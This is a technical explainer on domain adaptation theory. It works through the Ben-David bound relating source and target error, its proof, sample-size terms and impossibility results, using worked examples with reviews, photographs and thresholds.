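# Domain adaptation theory and how features that differ between domains make neural classifiers fail

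## Training on one domain and testing on another

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers trained on one kind of data and used to label another. This is common because labels cost money, and people who want a classifier for reviews or e-mails often have labelled examples from an earlier collection but few or none from where they plan to use it. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, called it impractical to label text for every domain of interest. A classifier usually makes more errors on the new kind of data than on data like its training data. In 2006 Shai Ben-David and colleagues began to work out how many more errors it can make and what limits that number. For neural networks, a further question is how features that differ between two domains make the network fail.

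In *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation*, Kouw, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) used word counts from 27,677 Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. They labelled reviews with more than three stars as positive and the rest as negative. They then trained logistic regression, a method that gives every word a weight and adds the weights up, on the book reviews alone. It mislabelled 18.8% of the kitchen reviews, compared with 9.5% when trained on labelled kitchen reviews. A likely reason, which Kouw and colleagues suggest but did not test word by word, is that the classifier gives large positive weights to words such as "interesting" and "insightful", which are good signs in book reviews but rarely appear in kitchen reviews.

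The theory describes this case with a handful of terms. For Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, a domain is a pair: a distribution D over inputs, and a labelling function f (the labelling rule) that gives, for each input, the probability that its label is 1. Book reviews are here the source domain, which supplies the labelled training data, and kitchen reviews are the target domain, on which someone uses the result. A classifier, or hypothesis, is a function h that assigns 0 or 1 to every input. The hypothesis class H is the set from which the learner chooses; in the example, every possible weighting of some 30,000 words. The source error of h is

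$$\varepsilon_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\,|h(x) - f_S(x)|$$

which is the probability that h is wrong on an input drawn from the source. If 80% of reviews with a certain wording are positive and h labels them all positive, that wording adds an error of 0.2, weighted by how often it occurs. The target error ε_T(h) is the same quantity with the target's distribution and labelling function.

Logistic regression trained on book reviews has an error of 14.5% on books and 18.8% on kitchen reviews. Users notice this rise of 4.3 percentage points. The classifier trained on kitchen labels has an error of 9.5% on kitchen reviews, so labelled kitchen reviews would have reduced the error by 9.3 points. This second gap is larger because the method makes more errors on books than on kitchen reviews even when it is trained and tested on the same domain.

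### What a source test set measures

Machine learning practitioners usually hold back some labelled data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part held back. With 10,000 held-out reviews, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error on the source domain, with probability at least 95%. This guarantee doesn't extend to the target domain, because its inputs come from a different distribution than the held-out reviews.

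Logistic regression trained on Amazon electronics reviews has an error of 11.6% on electronics reviews, 11.0% on kitchen reviews and 26.2% on book reviews. A user could not have predicted from the electronics data alone that the error would stay about the same on kitchen reviews but more than double on book reviews. In a spam-filtering experiment by Kouw and colleagues, logistic regression trained on e-mail mislabelled 80.4% of text messages, far worse than random guessing, but only 7.3% of e-mails. They attribute much of the difference between the domains to the shortened words in text messages. They also chose their methods' settings on held-out source data, and warn that the settings that work best there may not be the best for the target.

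How much a classifier's performance drops can also depend on which of the two domains it was trained on. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) studies classifiers that sort social-media posts by the moral concerns they express. The small language model DistilBERT, trained on one collection of posts, had a micro-F1 score of 0.772 on that collection and 0.623 on another (a perfect classifier scores 1). When it was trained on the second collection and tested on the first, its score dropped by only 0.015. A symmetric distance between the two collections is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain both drops.

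Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps considerably. *UDALM* (2021), a paper on adapting the language model BERT, includes a version of BERT fine-tuned only on book reviews that labels 91.75% of kitchen reviews correctly. Its 8.25% error is slightly lower than that of logistic regression trained with kitchen labels, although the two studies used different samples of the reviews. Transfer can still fail, however. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on top of existing language models, using restaurant and product reviews as the source. On movie reviews, the macro F1 score, an average over the two classes, stayed between 0.85 and 0.91. On financial news, the smallest of their three Qwen models scored 0.309 without adaptation. Giving every sentence the same label would have scored 0.28 or 0.38, depending on the label, so almost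 nothing had carried over from the reviews. The test had only 93 sentences, which makes the exact figure unreliable. FinBERT, an older and smaller model with extra pretraining on financial text, scored 0.902 on the same sentences, so the text a model is pretrained on evidently matters a lot.

### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored as P(x)P(y given x) or as P(y)P(x given y). Each kind of shift changes one factor and keeps the other fixed. In an invented example, the source domain consists of electronics reviews, and the only feature is whether a review contains the word "small". The classifier labels a review positive if it contains the word and negative otherwise, and its source error is 20%.

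In covariate shift the inputs change and the probability of each label given the input stays the same:

| | P(small) | P(positive given small) | P(positive given no small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The error rises to 28% because more of the reviews now lack the word, and its absence is weak evidence. The classifier is still the best one available from this single feature.

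A change in label frequencies, or label shift, leaves the inputs within each class as they were:

| | P(positive) | P(small given positive) | P(small given negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Target | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Here the classifier's error is about 24%, whereas labelling every review positive gives an error of 10%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a review without "small" is positive has risen from 0.3 to 0.72, so labelling those reviews negative, as before, is now usually wrong.

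In the third kind the labelling rule itself changes. Kouw and colleagues give the example of people who like small electronics and dislike small cars:

| | P(small) | P(positive given small) | P(positive given no small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The error rises to 55%. Someone monitoring the reviews without their labels would not notice the change, because half of them contain "small" both before and after it.

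In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) call a change in the inputs X shift, and a change in the labels given the inputs Y|X shift, or concept shift. Most data do not fit these categories neatly. In the first table, the share of positive reviews also falls from 60% to 36%, purely as a by-product, so a change in label frequencies alone does not show which kind of shift has occurred. Much of the work on covariate shift assumes that the labelling rule is the same in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues do not assume this, and ask only whether some single classifier in H has a small joint error on the two domains.

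### Density, support and density ratio

The density of a distribution at an input is its probability per unit of input space there. When bins have equal width, their probabilities can be used in place of densities. Suppose the inputs to a photograph classifier are sorted into two such bins, dark and bright. The old camera (the source) produced 90% dark photographs and 10% bright ones, and a new camera (the target) produces 20% and 80%. The density ratio, target density divided by source density, is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 in the dark bin and 0.8/0.1 = 8 in the bright bin. If the classifier mislabels 5% of dark photographs and 40% of bright ones, whichever camera took them, the source error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 8.5%, and the target error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 33%.

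The density ratio can convert source error into target error. If each source photograph is weighted by the density ratio of its bin, the error on source data also comes out at 33%. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) describes a family of methods that train on source examples weighted by their importance to the target. Under covariate shift, with accurate weights and enough data, such a classifier converges to the one that target labels would have produced. Weighting works less well with small samples. Out of 1,000 photographs from the old camera, the 100 bright ones would carry 80% of the total weight, so the classifier would in effect learn mostly from 100 examples.

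The support of a distribution is roughly the region to which it gives non-zero probability, or more exactly the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Suppose the old camera never took a bright photograph. The bright bin then lies outside the source support, so the ratio there has a zero in the denominator and no weighting can help. The error measured on a test set from the old camera would be 5%, but the target error could be anything from 1%, if the classifier gets every bright photograph right, to 81%, if it gets every one wrong. Chen and Xia state formally that the source distribution does not constrain the probability of a label given an input outside the source support. An assumption can constrain it, for instance that nearby inputs have the same label.

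A low-density region is one where the source distribution places little or no probability. The term is meaningful only relative to a stated space, because two photographs can be far apart in pixel values but close together in the features a network computes from them.

### Two kinds of domain-variant feature

A domain-variant feature is an input property whose distribution or relation to the label differs between domains. A domain-invariant feature has the same distribution and the same relation to the label in every domain. People often confuse a change in a feature's distribution with a change in its relation to the label.

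A feature can differ between domains in its distribution or in its relationship to the label. Brightness differs in the first way when the old and new photographs come from different cameras. Its distribution changes a great deal, but in both sets it is unrelated to what the photograph shows. Grass can differ in the second way. Suppose half of the photographs in each domain show cows and half show camels. In the source, 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels stand on grass, and the rest stand on sand. In the target, each animal stands on grass half the time. Grass appears in 50% of the photographs in both domains, but the probability that an animal on grass is a cow falls from 0.9 in the source to 0.5 in the target. A classifier that used only the ground to identify the animal would have a source error of 10% and a target error of 50%. An association that is present in the source and absent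 in the target, like this one between grass and cows, is called a spurious correlation.

The cow example also shows that the kind of shift depends on which features we consider. If we consider the whole photograph, the change is covariate shift, because a cow is labelled a cow on any ground and only the proportions change, with cows on sand rising from 5% to 25% of all photographs. The labelling rule changes if we consider only the ground.

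These two situations call for different explanations of failure. Grass predicted the label in training, so using it made statistical sense, and the explanation must show why the classifier relied on the ground when it could also have used the animal's shape. Brightness did not help predict the label, so the explanation must show how training leaves a network sensitive to it anyway, or leaves the network's output poorly determined at brightness values that were rare in training. Evidence for either explanation is weak evidence for the other. Some real features both predict the label in training and change in frequency between domains. For example, "insightful" was tied to the label in book reviews and is rare in kitchen reviews.

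### Networks and how they learn

Most of the later theory and experiments concern neural networks, often ReLU networks. Each layer of a ReLU network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and replaces negative results with zero. This replacement, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Because every other operation is linear, the network computes a function made of linear pieces joined at their edges. The output of the last hidden layer is the representation, and a final linear step turns it into a score for each label. Gradient descent sets the weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the training labels. It computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands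 of times. The gradient is an average over training examples, so a region without examples adds nothing to it. Training can also leave some layers unchanged. Tran and colleagues kept their language models frozen and trained only a small network on top of the representation. For the smallest Qwen model, that representation had 1,024 numbers per text.

Four kinds of evidence help explain why neural classifiers fail in a new domain. Theorems bound the target error under stated assumptions, or prove what gradient descent does in networks simple enough to analyse. In controlled experiments, researchers change one feature and hold the rest fixed, so they can attribute any new errors to that feature. In studies of real shifts, they compare the distance between two domains with the rise in error, though the domains usually differ in several ways at once. Researchers also test remedies by removing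 a suspect feature or using more varied training data, then measuring whether the target error falls.

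## The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Someone with labelled book reviews and unlabelled kitchen reviews can measure the source error on held-out book reviews and compare the inputs of the two domains. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved an upper bound on the target error that depends on these two measurements. The bound also includes a third quantity, the joint error, which nobody can measure without target labels.

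### A first bound, and two things wrong with it

The disagreement ε_S(h, g) is the probability that two classifiers h and g give different labels to a source input, and ε_T(h, g) is the same probability for a target input. If f_S and f_T are the labelling functions of the source and target, h has source error ε_S(h, f_S) and target error ε_T(h, f_T).

The paper starts from a standard distance between distributions, the variation divergence (also called the L1 divergence):

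$$d_1(D_S, D_T) = 2\sup_{B}\,\big|\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[B] - \Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[B]\big|$$

Here B ranges over all measurable sets of inputs, and "sup" means the largest value, or the value the differences approach if none is largest. In the camera example, 90% of the old camera's photographs and 20% of the new camera's are dark. If the cameras differ in nothing else, the variation divergence is 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4. The divergence reaches its maximum of 2 when the domains have no inputs in common.

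Theorem 1 of the paper holds for any classifier h:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\}$$

The proof gets from the source error to the target error in two steps. The first replaces the source labels with the target's labels on the same source inputs, which changes the error by at most the average difference between the two labelling functions over those inputs. The second replaces the source inputs with target inputs, which changes the error by at most d₁. Doing the steps in the opposite order gives the average over target inputs instead, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two averages.

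The divergence term is twice as large as it needs to be. In their lecture slides *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, Feng and Tian (2024) derive the same bound with half the divergence. Moving from source to target lowers the probability of some inputs and raises that of others by the same total amount. Only the gains can add errors, but d₁ counts both gains and losses. For the photograph classifier with a source error of 8.5%, the printed theorem gives a ceiling of 0.085 + 1.4 = 1.485, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Halving the divergence lowers the ceiling to 0.785, compared with an actual target error of 0.33.

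Ben-David and colleagues had two other complaints about this bound. One is that nobody can estimate the variation divergence from finite samples without assuming something about the distributions. Continuous inputs almost never repeat exactly, so the set of observed source inputs contains all of the source sample and none of the target sample. The divergence between the two samples is therefore 2, even if both came from the same domain. The problem remains when the number of possible inputs is finite but large. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, cite a result by Batu and colleagues that with n possible inputs, a test may need a sample of the order of n^(2/3) to detect even a large variation divergence. If an input records which of 1,600 words a review contains, n is 2^1600 and n^(2/3) is around 10^321.

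The other complaint is that the supremum is taken over sets unrelated to the classifiers in use. Kifer and colleagues give the example of two distributions over real numbers that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is 5. If one domain is uniform on [0, 1] and the other is uniform on the same interval without those numbers, the missing numbers have probability 0.1 in the first domain and 0 in the second, so the variation divergence is 0.2. Yet for any cut-off t, the two domains' probabilities of a number above t differ by less than one in a billion. A classifier that only compares its input with a cut-off would perform practically the same on both.

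### Measuring distance with the classifiers themselves

Kifer and colleagues proposed the A-distance to detect changes in data streams. It compares two distributions only on a chosen family of sets, A, such as circles or rectangles on a map for someone monitoring pollution over a region. The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set in A.

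In domain adaptation the classifiers supply the family. Each h in the hypothesis class H marks out a region I(h), the inputs that it labels 1, and the H-divergence is

$$d_{H}(D_S, D_T) = 2\sup_{h\in H}\,\big|\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[I(h)] - \Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[I(h)]\big|$$

The H-divergence cannot exceed the variation divergence, because it is a supremum over fewer sets. If H consists of threshold classifiers on the real line, the H-divergence is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which statisticians have long used to compare two samples.

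A bound on error needs a different family, though. Whether h errs on an input depends on the label as well as on h, and the label is unknown in the target. The way round this is to compare h with another classifier in H that is known, or assumed, to be good, and to ask how often the two disagree. The relevant sets are then the disagreement sets, the regions where one classifier in H outputs 1 and another outputs 0. Ben-David and colleagues write HΔH for the class of functions that mark out such regions, and the HΔH-divergence is

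$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\,\big|\varepsilon_S(h,h') - \varepsilon_T(h,h')\big|$$

The two divergences can be far apart, as they are in the example of the cows and camels. Let H contain just two classifiers. One labels an animal a cow if it is shaped like a cow, and the other if it stands on grass. In both domains, half of all animals are cows and half of all animals stand on grass, so each classifier labels half the photographs "cow" and the H-divergence is 0. But the two classifiers disagree on 10% of photographs in the source (cows on sand and camels on grass) and on 50% in the target, so the HΔH-divergence is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8.

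This difference matters for the history of the theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, published the first version in 2006, and stated it with the H-divergence:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_H(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

plus a term for estimating the source error from a sample. Here λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that one classifier in H achieves. Their proof, however, compares the probabilities of a disagreement set in the two domains, and d_H does not in general limit that difference. The animals are a counterexample. The ground classifier has a source error of 0.1, the H-divergence is 0, and λ is 0 because the shape classifier is always right. The 2006 formula would put the target error at no more than 0.1, and it is 0.5. With half the HΔH-divergence the ceiling is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 =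 0.5, which is correct and in this case exact.

A year later, three of the same people and two colleagues corrected the theorem in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues). They restated it with half the HΔH-divergence and described this as a small correction. The 2010 paper keeps the corrected form. The error was harmless for cut-offs on a line. Two cut-offs disagree on an interval, and an interval is one half-line minus another, so its probabilities in the two domains differ by at most d_H. This bound is not guaranteed for richer classes.

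Because the HΔH-divergence depends on H, it can be small even for domains that have no inputs in common. Suppose the old camera prints the date in a corner of every photograph and the new one does not. The two supports do not overlap, so the variation divergence is 2 and weighting by density ratio is impossible. But if no classifier in H uses that corner, the date adds nothing to the HΔH-divergence. Ben-David and colleagues note more generally that differences in support affect their bound only where they coincide with regions on which classifiers in H disagree.

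The dependence on H is also a drawback, because a richer class has more disagreement sets and so a divergence at least as large. If H contained every possible classifier, the disagreement sets would be all the measurable sets and the HΔH-divergence would equal the variation divergence.

### The joint error

The 2010 paper defines the ideal joint hypothesis h* as the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and λ as that sum:

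$$\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*) = \min_{h\in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$$

Both errors here must come from a single classifier. If the best classifier were chosen separately for each domain, the sum of the two errors would generally be smaller, but the proof would not work.

When the labelling rule changes and the inputs do not, λ is the only term in the bound that reflects the change. In the example with the word "small", half of the reviews contain the word in both domains, so every divergence between the inputs is 0. Only four classifiers are possible with this one feature. The one with the lowest combined error across the two domains is still the original, which labels a review positive if it contains "small". It has a source error of 0.2 and a target error of 0.55, so λ = 0.75. The bound on its target error is therefore 0.2 + 0 + 0.75 = 0.95, which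 is correct but too loose to be very informative.

Source labels can still be useful when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues give the example of target labels that are the reverse of the source labels. If the inputs are the same in both domains, every classifier is wrong in one domain wherever it is right in the other, so λ is 1. Someone who knew about the reversal could flip every source label and train on the result. The bound concerns a classifier trained on the original source labels, which would do badly on the target.

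Part of λ may be unrelated to any difference between the domains. If source and target are identical and the best classifier in H has an error of 10%, then λ is 20%, and the bound on that classifier's target error is 30%. Theorem 1 would give 10%. Feng and Tian point out this factor of three in their versions of the bound, so the newer theorem is not an improvement in every case. The book and kitchen reviews are a realistic example. Logistic regression trained on each domain's own labels had errors of 14.5% and 9.5%. If no weighting of the words did better, λ would be at least 24%, and the bound for the book-trained classifier would be at least 38.5% even without the divergence term. Its measured error on kitchen reviews was 18.8%. A better weighting than the trained ones probably exists, which would reduce λ by an unknown amount.

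### The proof

The proof uses the triangle inequality for classification error. If h mislabels an input, then either h* also mislabels it, or h and h* disagree on it. Applied to the target domain, this gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h, h^*)$$

(If labels are partly random, the same inequality follows from |h − f| ≤ |h − h*| + |h* − f| at each input.) The last term compares two classifiers, so it no longer involves the target labels, only the target inputs. The next step carries it over to the source inputs. The amount by which the disagreement between h and h* can change from one domain to the other is, by the definition of the HΔH-divergence, at most half of that divergence:

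$$\varepsilon_T(h, h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h, h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T)$$

On a source input, h and h* can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so

$$\varepsilon_S(h, h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$$

Substituting each inequality into the one before it gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$$

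and the last two terms are λ. So the target error is at most the source error, plus half the HΔH-divergence, plus the joint error.

Most of the slack in the bound usually comes from the divergence. The proof needs only the change in disagreement between h and h* from one domain to the other, but since h* is unknown, the theorem uses the largest change for any pair of classifiers in H. The two uses of the triangle inequality can also loosen the bound. For example, an input that h classifies correctly still adds to the bound on h's error if h* misclassifies it.

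The divergence and λ stay the same if source and target are swapped, so the same proof also bounds the source error in terms of the target error. The two errors therefore differ by at most half the divergence plus λ.

Nothing in the argument requires h* to be the best joint classifier. Any member of H would do, and h* is simply the choice that gives the lowest ceiling. Feng and Tian use the best classifier for the target, h_T, instead. Suppose a learner has so much source data that it finds the classifier ĥ with the smallest source error in H. The source error of ĥ is then no larger than that of h_T, and the bound becomes

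$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T) + 2\,\varepsilon_S(h_T) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T)$$

This form of the bound compares the classifier trained on the source with the best classifier for the target. Training on the source adds little target error if the best target classifier is also accurate on the source and the divergence between the domains is small.

### An example with thresholds

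In a simple example, the input is one number and H is the class of threshold classifiers, which output 1 above some threshold t and 0 otherwise. The source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target is uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. Two classifiers in H give different outputs only on the interval between their thresholds, so the HΔH-divergence depends on how much the probability of such an interval can differ between the domains. The domains have the same density from 0.5 to 1, so that part of an interval adds nothing to the difference. The interval from 0 to 0.5 has probability 0.5 in the source and 0 in the target, and the interval from 1 to 1.5 has probability 0 in the source and 0.5 in the target. No interval has a larger difference, because the differences cancel in an interval that includes parts of both. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 0.5.

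In each row of the table the true labels also follow a threshold, the same one in both domains, so λ is 0.

| True threshold | Learned threshold | Source error | Ceiling on target error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With a true threshold of 0.6 and a learned one of 0.62, the classifier errs only on inputs between those two values. Such inputs are equally common in both domains, so the error is the same in both. The bound is 0.5 higher because other pairs of thresholds in H disagree on inputs between 1 and 1.5.

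With a true threshold of 1.0, every source input has the label 0. A learner trained only on source data can place its threshold anywhere from 1.0 upwards without making a training error. If it picks 1.5, it labels every target input 0 and is wrong on half of them, which is the maximum the bound allows. If it picks 1.0, it makes no errors. The bound is the same for both classifiers because both have zero source error, and source error is the only term in the bound that depends on the classifier.

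The theorem thus describes the worst case. Its ceiling on the target error holds for every classifier in H at once, including one the learner chose after looking at the data. It does not predict the error of any particular classifier, and a larger divergence need not mean more errors. Suppose the true threshold is 0.6, the learned one is 0.62, and the target moves to [2, 3]. Half the divergence rises to 1, its maximum, and the ceiling rises to 1.02. But the target error falls from 0.02 to 0, because both thresholds give every target input the label 1.

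### Estimating the divergence by telling the domains apart

A user who wants a number from the bound needs the divergence, and can get at it with unlabelled inputs alone. Take equally many from each domain, and train a classifier from H to tell which domain an input came from. Suppose this domain classifier assigns to the source a share p of the source inputs and a share q of the target inputs. Its error rate on the pooled sample is

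$$\text{err} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1-p) + q], \qquad\text{so}\qquad p - q = 1 - 2\,\text{err}$$

The difference p − q is how much more often its "source" region occurs in one sample than in the other, which is what the H-divergence measures. The best domain classifier in H has the largest difference, and the divergence between the two samples is

$$\hat d_H = 2\,(1 - 2\min_{h\in H}\text{err}(h))$$

This holds if H contains the reverse of each of its classifiers, as the set of linear classifiers does. The divergence is 0 when the best domain classifier has an error of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and 2 when it makes no errors. For the two cameras, the best rule attributes dark photographs to the old camera and the rest to the new one. It is wrong on 10% of the old photographs and 20% of the new ones, an average of 15%, so the divergence is 2(1 − 2 × 0.15) = 1.4, which agrees with the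 direct calculation.

In practice this procedure can give too low a number. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, even approximately, so no known method is fast on every data set. In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues instead minimised a smooth, convex substitute for the error rate, as is usual in machine learning. The resulting classifier may make more errors than the best one. If the best domain classifier has an error of 15% and training finds one with 25%, the estimate is 1.0 instead of 1.4.

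The bound also needs the HΔH-divergence, but a domain classifier from H estimates the H-divergence. For the cows and camels, neither shape nor ground alone distinguishes the domains better than guessing, so the estimate is 0. To distinguish them, a domain classifier would have to test whether shape and ground conflict. Assigning every conflicting photograph to the target misclassifies 10% of the source and 50% of the target. The average error is 30%, which gives the correct HΔH-divergence of 2(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.8. For linear classifiers, such a domain classifier is a small network that combines two linear units, and it is no easier to optimise than one unit.

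An upper bound on the target error must be certain not to be too low, so the 2006 paper warns that its estimate does not give a valid one. The estimate can still be useful for comparisons. Ben-David and colleagues used it to compare input representations in their tagging experiments and pairs of domains in their later sentiment experiments.

### How many inputs the guarantee needs

Even a perfect optimiser would find the divergence between two samples, which can differ from the divergence between the domains. The full theorem in the 2010 paper therefore has one more term. For m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of these inputs, every h in H satisfies

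$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The letter d on its own is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single point either label but can never label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0. Linear classifiers on 1,600 features have a VC dimension of 1,601.

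The VC dimension appears in the bound because the guarantee has to cover all the disagreement sets at once. For one fixed set, the chance that its shares in two large samples deviate much from the true probabilities is exponentially small. H may define infinitely many sets, but they can split a pooled sample of 2m′ points in only a limited number of ways. Thresholds, for example, split 10,000 different points in only 10,001 of the 2^10,000 conceivable ways. For a family with VC dimension d, Kifer and colleagues bound the number of splits by about (2m′)^d and multiply the chance of a deviation by this bound to obtain their guarantee. The logarithm of (2m′)^d is d·log(2m′), which explains the form of the term under the square root. The further factor of 2 is there because Ben-David and colleagues take the VC dimension of HΔH to be at most twice that of H.

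The following values are for δ = 0.05:

| Unlabelled inputs per domain | Thresholds (d = 1) | Linear, 1,600 features (d = 1,601) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.27 | 9.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 98,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The review data in the 2010 paper had 1,600 features and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, so the last column applies to it. A bound of more than 9.7 is useless, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 at about 727,000 reviews per domain, and reaches 0.1 only at about 98 million. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. They left the term out when they compared measured errors with the shape of a related bound, which covers training on a mixture of source and target labels.

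The theorem uses half the divergence, so it needs only half of the sampling error, and the printed constant of 4 could be 2. With 5,000 inputs, the sampling term would then be about 4.9 instead of 9.7, and some 23 million inputs would bring it to 0.1. The calculation has to allow for any distribution and for the worst disagreement set, so the sampling error in real data may well be much smaller, but the theorem provides no way to check whether it is.

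The formula uses the true source error, which a user also has to estimate. The 2006 version includes a term for when this error is estimated from the classifier's own training data. With 1,600 labelled reviews and a VC dimension of 1,601, the term is about 2.6, again more than any probability can be. A held-out source test set easily solves this problem by giving a much closer estimate that doesn't depend on the VC dimension.

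### Why the joint error stays unknown

No amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate λ, because λ includes the target error of h*, and Ben-David and colleagues assume no relationship between the labelling functions of the two domains.

In the threshold example, let the source be uniform on [0, 1], with the label 1 above 0.6, and let the target be uniform on [0.5, 1.5] as before. If target inputs also have the label 1 above 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. If every target input instead has the label 0, the best joint choice is a threshold of 1.5, which is always right on the target but wrong on the 40% of source inputs above 0.6, so λ is 0.4. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases. A user who assumed that λ was 0 would calculate a ceiling of 0.5 on the target error of the classifier with threshold 0.6, but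 in the second case that error is 0.9.

Target labels would allow a user to estimate λ, but they would also make the bound unnecessary. With 1,000 labelled target inputs, a user can measure the target error of a finished classifier directly, to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% probability. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For product reviews, they assume that λ is negligible, reasoning that a classifier with positive weights on all positive words and negative weights on all negative words should work for any product. This is a judgement about language that does not come from the theorem, and every use of the bound without target labels depends on some judgement of this kind.

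## What no learner can guarantee without target labels

The bound in the previous section applies to every classifier in H, including one from a learner that only minimises its source error. A learner that also uses the unlabelled target inputs might do well even where the divergence or the joint error λ is large. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no learner can guarantee low target error in either case.

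In Ben-David and colleagues' model, a learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and may output any classifier, including one outside H. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its target error is within ε of the lowest target error in H. An assumption about the domains suffices if a single learner succeeds on every pair of domains that satisfies it, with sample sizes that depend only on ε and δ. They examined three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ.

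A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for a low target error. Suppose λ is 0.01 and half the divergence is 0.02. The lowest source error in H is then at most 0.01, and a learner with enough source data can get within 0.01 of it if H has a finite VC dimension. By the bound, the target error is at most 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, the same reasoning works for the other bounds it covers that add a distance and a joint error, even with the simplest learning algorithm.

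Even under covariate shift, where each input has the same label in both domains, a guarantee requires both λ and the divergence to be small. If either may be large, every learner fails on some pair of domains.

### Odd and even points

Points on a line are enough to show the case of a large λ. They lie between 0 and 1, at multiples of a small number ξ. The source is uniform over the odd multiples, all labelled 0, and the target is uniform over the even multiples, all labelled 1. H consists of threshold classifiers, which here output 1 below the threshold and 0 at or above it. If ξ is about 0.0005, each domain has 1,000 points.

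Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains, so one rule, "odd points 0, even points 1", is correct everywhere. The HΔH-divergence is only 0.002. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and since odd and even points alternate, an interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other, and each point has a probability of 0.001.

Yet λ is almost 1. Raising the threshold past an even point corrects one target error, and raising it past the next odd point adds one source error. These changes cancel, so every threshold has a combined error of either 0.999 or 1. A threshold of 0 labels everything 0, so it makes no source errors but gets every target point wrong. Its target error is therefore 1, which equals the bound of 0 + 0.001 + 0.999. The paper gives the divergence as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ, and the argument still holds with the values that follow from its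 own definitions, which are about 4ξ and 1 − 2ξ.

Ben-David and colleagues extend this failure to every possible learner by adding an alternative target domain with the same even points, all labelled 0. Covariate shift still holds, and the divergence is the same because it depends only on the inputs. In both cases, a learner receives odd points labelled 0 and even points without labels, so its data can't distinguish the two cases. Any prediction its classifier makes on a target point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the two errors add up to 1 and at least one is 0.5 or more. For example, a classifier that labels 300 of the 1,000 target points 1 has an error of 0.7 if the true labels are all 1 and 0.3 if they are all 0.

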